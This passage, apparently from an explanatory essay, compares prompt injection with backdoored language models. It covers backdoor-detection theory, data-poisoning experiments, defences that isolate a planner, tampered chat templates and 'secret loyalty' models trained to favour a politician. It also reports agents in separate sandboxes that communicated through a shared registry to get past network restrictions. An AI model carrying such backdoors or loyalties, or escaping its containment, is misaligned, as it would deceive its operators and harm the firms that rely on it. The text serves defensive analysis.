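2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
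3. The attacker chooses a tampered function *f*\* that gives a different answer on *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and must tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about

1 − *c* × *d* × ε, or one half if that is larger,

where *c* is a constant and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the available functions can fit. A rarer trigger makes ε smaller and so helps this defender, although it makes blind testing harder. To change the answer on almost nothing but the trigger, the attacker has to choose an odd function, and the oddity shows when the defender compares it with simpler functions that mostly agree with it.

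Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, are easy to defend because a backdoor that affects very few inputs can only be reached after an unusually long series. The defender can detect it by counting the questions.

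The game is easier for the defender than real life in one respect, because the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could make the honest and tampered cases look exactly alike. But the game is also harder, because the defender gets no records of how the attacker made the function. Christiano and colleagues note that in their impossibility proof, a defender who had the secret key used to build the function could easily spot the trigger. This is a theoretical argument for keeping full training records.

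### Learning a trigger back from examples

The newest reply, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), concerns attackers who can only poison training data. Such an attacker relies on training to teach the model which inputs are triggers, so they can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from labelled examples. If the model can learn the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too.

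Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using one simple secret rule and one designed to be as hard to learn as a cryptographic code. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models classified new inputs under the simple rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both sets of models did no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

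The defender in this theorem has a representative set of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers. After one strange payment, the building firm would have at most one trigger. Kaneko also tried to produce examples by searching the backdoored model with an existing tool. This worked when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, though it often took more examples, and it mostly failed with ten phrases. So the theorem removes the cryptographic barrier for this kind of attacker but leaves the problem of finding a trigger. It also does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly, as in the Lazarus experiments.

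### What carries over to language models

The proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden from someone inspecting the weights do not cover ordinary language models. They apply only to models that the developer has scrambled, or that have a single layer of random features or a fixed random first layer of a particular kind. Most of the theorems also concern models that choose between labels, whereas an agent writes text and calls tools.

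The result for defenders who see only a model's answers carries over best, because the method adds a component to any existing model. A firm that rents a model over the internet should assume that querying it cannot rule out a backdoor planted by an expert developer. The theory is less settled for a firm that holds the weights. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They aimed to build a backdoor that a defender could not trigger even with full access to the weights.

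All these constructions require an attacker who controls the model and knows a lot of cryptography. Someone who poisons web pages has neither advantage, and Kaneko's theorem suggests that they cannot make up for this with a cleverer rule. The proofs therefore give little reason to give up on detectors, though they are a strong reason to care who trained a model.

### The two risks side by side

| | Attack through inputs | Backdoor |
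|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker needs a way to put text where the agent will read it. | The attacker needs influence over the training data or weights, and sometimes also a way to deliver the trigger. |
| Timing | The attack begins after the firm puts the agent to work. | The attacker acts before the firm installs the model, and the harm waits for the trigger. |
| Visible evidence | The hostile text often remains in the mailbox or on the web page. | The trigger may look ordinary, and nobody can read the fault in the weights. |
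| Repeated attempts | Attackers usually need several, which gives the firm a chance to notice. | One may be enough, because the attacker can practise on the model beforehand. |
| Repair | The firm can block the text or tighten permissions at once, but new wording may work. | The safest repair is to replace the model, because other repairs can leave traces of the backdoor. |
| Many deployments at once | One text may work on many agents, but the attacker has to get it to each of them. | Every copy has the same fault, and a date or common phrase could activate many copies together. |

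The table describes typical cases, and there are exceptions. An attacker who poisons public web pages cannot test the backdoor on the finished model before its release, and may need to trigger a backdoor several times if it works only 8% of the time. An injection can leave no trace if the attacker controls the web page and removes the text afterwards.

### When the planning model has the backdoor

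Systems such as CaMeL protect an agent by having a planning model write the plan before anything from outside can influence it. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a similar design, which checks an agent's tool calls against a list that an isolated planner draws up from the user's instruction alone. The paper calls it "mathematically impossible" for an attacker to influence that list. This is true only of an attacker who works through outside text, because someone who has changed the planner's weights can influence the list without sending the agent anything.

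Isolation still helps against some backdoors, since a planner that never reads invoices will not be exposed to a trigger hidden in one. But isolation does not help when the trigger appears in the manager's own request. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, these triggers worked far more often than those an attacker had to place.

Dongol's security proof depends on the planner. It compares an agent with an imaginary twin that never obeys injected text. If a backdoored planner writes a plan that emails the firm's bank details to a thief, the twin sends the same email, so the agent passes. The theorem is still correct, because it assumes a trusted planner and does not cover whether it plans correctly.

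In agents that divide work between a planner and an executor, a corrupted planner may also do more damage than a corrupted executor. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for such agents, found that tampering with the planner's standing instructions caused worse failures than tampering with the executor's. The planner's errors spread through every later step. The experiment altered prompts rather than weights, but errors from a backdoor would presumably spread the same way.

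The building firm's redesigned assistant has this weakness because its policy accepts any account number the planner writes into the program. A stricter policy would require every account number to come from the supplier register. With that policy and the bank's own limits, the planner could still pay a real supplier twice, but it could not pay anyone outside the register.

*CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for controlling agents, assumes that an attacker already controls the planner. It separates the model's proposal of an action from the decision to allow it and from its effect in the outside world. A check outside the model can reject a forbidden payment whether the proposal came from an injection, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake. The design does not stop a hostile planner from giving bad advice, writing harmful text or refusing to work.

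Some people object that a capable agent will find a way around any such barrier. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses this objection and describes an internal test in which agents in separate sandboxes used a shared software registry to communicate and get past network restrictions. Developers had turned off some of the models' safeguards for the test. The paper argues that such failures do not make containment useless in principle. That seems right for the invoice assistant, because a limit inside the bank's computers is much harder for it to get around than a restriction on the machine where it runs. The objection is stronger for coding agents, which need broad access to the kinds of systems that confine them.

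### When outside text supplies the trigger

An attacker can combine both methods by putting a backdoor's trigger phrase in an email or file. The phrase doesn't have to contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for hostile instructions may let it through. IAPS imagines an intelligence service whose insiders at many companies add a passphrase to files that a backdoored coding agent will read.

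An attacker who relies on a trigger phrase needs access both to plant the backdoor in the model and to put the phrase in its input, and the defender can stop the attack at either point. A clean model would treat the phrase as ordinary text, and a backdoored model that never received it would work normally.

Attackers can also tamper with the files that come with a model. Many open-weight models include a chat template, a file that arranges messages into the text the model reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes templates that add an attacker's instructions to this text when a condition the attacker chose is met. As with a backdoor in the weights, the attacker tampers before the model is installed. But the weights stay unchanged, and the model follows hostile instructions in the text it reads, as in a prompt injection.

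Defences built for only one of the two risks can miss a tampered template. Injection filters inspect users' messages and retrieved documents, but the template adds its text after that inspection. The model also gives the added text high authority, so a model that follows instructions more faithfully is easier to exploit. A checksum of the weights alone would still match, but a checksum of every file in the download would reveal the change if the firm had a trusted original to compare.

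### From simple triggers to secret loyalties

*AI Integrity*, written for IAPS by Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne, ranks political bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties from least to most sophisticated. It describes bias as fairly easy to detect by asking the model about sensitive subjects many times. It calls basic backdoors "already technically feasible", and the planted-backdoor experiments confirm this. A secret loyalty requires more of the model, which would have to look for ways to help the attacker on its own.

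Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the most serious long-term threat, but they present this threat as a forecast. They judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence, independence and situational awareness that such loyalties would require. Models have become more capable since, so that judgement may already be out of date, but no experiment has yet produced a loyalty of the kind they fear.

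The closest experiment is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with up to 32 billion parameters, to encourage users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would help a particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. The models gave this encouragement in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, in at most 2.5% where the user's views did not fit, and in at most 1% where a different politician stood to gain.

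Five methods of questioning the models revealed nothing until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best method worked only 17% of the time. An automated auditor given both the politician and the condition detected the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But it also detected similar behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before any tampering, so a positive result was weak evidence of a backdoor.

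The loyalty was hard to install, needing about 60,000 training examples to work 70% of the time, while a fixed trigger phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000. It was also fragile, appearing in no more than 3% of the automated auditor's conversations with models whose training data was at most one-eighth poisoned. This helps explain why audits missed the loyalty and suggests that it would have done little harm outside settings like those it was trained on.

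Checking the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When one-eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was. The samples are tiny, but a developer who found even one such conversation would have a reason to investigate.

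Lamerton and Roger's models fall between a simple backdoor and a full secret loyalty. They are triggered by a kind of situation rather than a phrase, and their replies vary, but they do not plan or look for new ways to help the politician. Research on them is reasonably useful for auditing today's models, but it is a poor basis for predicting how a model that could plan would behave.

### Which risk is larger

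The main argument for worrying more about backdoors is scale. In a scenario set in 2028, Banerjee and Aarne imagine that Chinese intelligence has poisoned an American coding agent that millions of engineers use. The agent adds subtle flaws to software for nine months, and afterwards nobody can tell which code is safe. A single successful backdoor could do more damage than years of fraudulent invoices. A government may also be willing to wait years for a trigger, and it has the money to get people inside an AI company.

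However, a backdoor requires access to the model before the firm installs it, while anyone with an email account can attempt an injection. Injections also threaten firms whose models nobody has tampered with. The public record contains almost no confirmed cases of harm from backdoored weights, but this is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because detection is poor. Banerjee and Aarne themselves leave criminals off their list of likely attackers, because ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. They rank governments as the most likely attackers, and a government is unlikely to target a building firm unless the firm works on something sensitive.

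An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose that 10,000 firms use the same assistant. Each year, injections succeed against 1% of them, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone activates a backdoor affecting all of them. On average,

- injections hit 10,000 × 1% = 100 firms a year;
- the backdoor hits 10,000 × 0.1% = 10 firms a year.

If each incident costs the same, injections cost ten times as much on average. But they hit a similar number of firms each year, whereas the backdoor hits none in most years and then all 10,000 at once. An individual firm should worry more about injections, which are ten times as likely to cause it a loss. An insurer, a government or the model's developer might reasonably worry more about the backdoor, because it could not absorb 10,000 losses in the same week. The backdoor would also have the higher average cost if the yearly chance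 of a backdoor attack were above 1%, and nobody has measured that chance.

Attackers may turn more to backdoors as models get better at resisting injections. Each improvement makes weaknesses harder to find through inputs, so a weakness that an attacker already knows becomes more useful. For now, the building firm should expect most attacks to arrive by email. The main exception is the bookkeeping model that a stranger posted online. Backdoors are hard for most attackers because they need early access to the model, but the firm would give the stranger that access by installing it.
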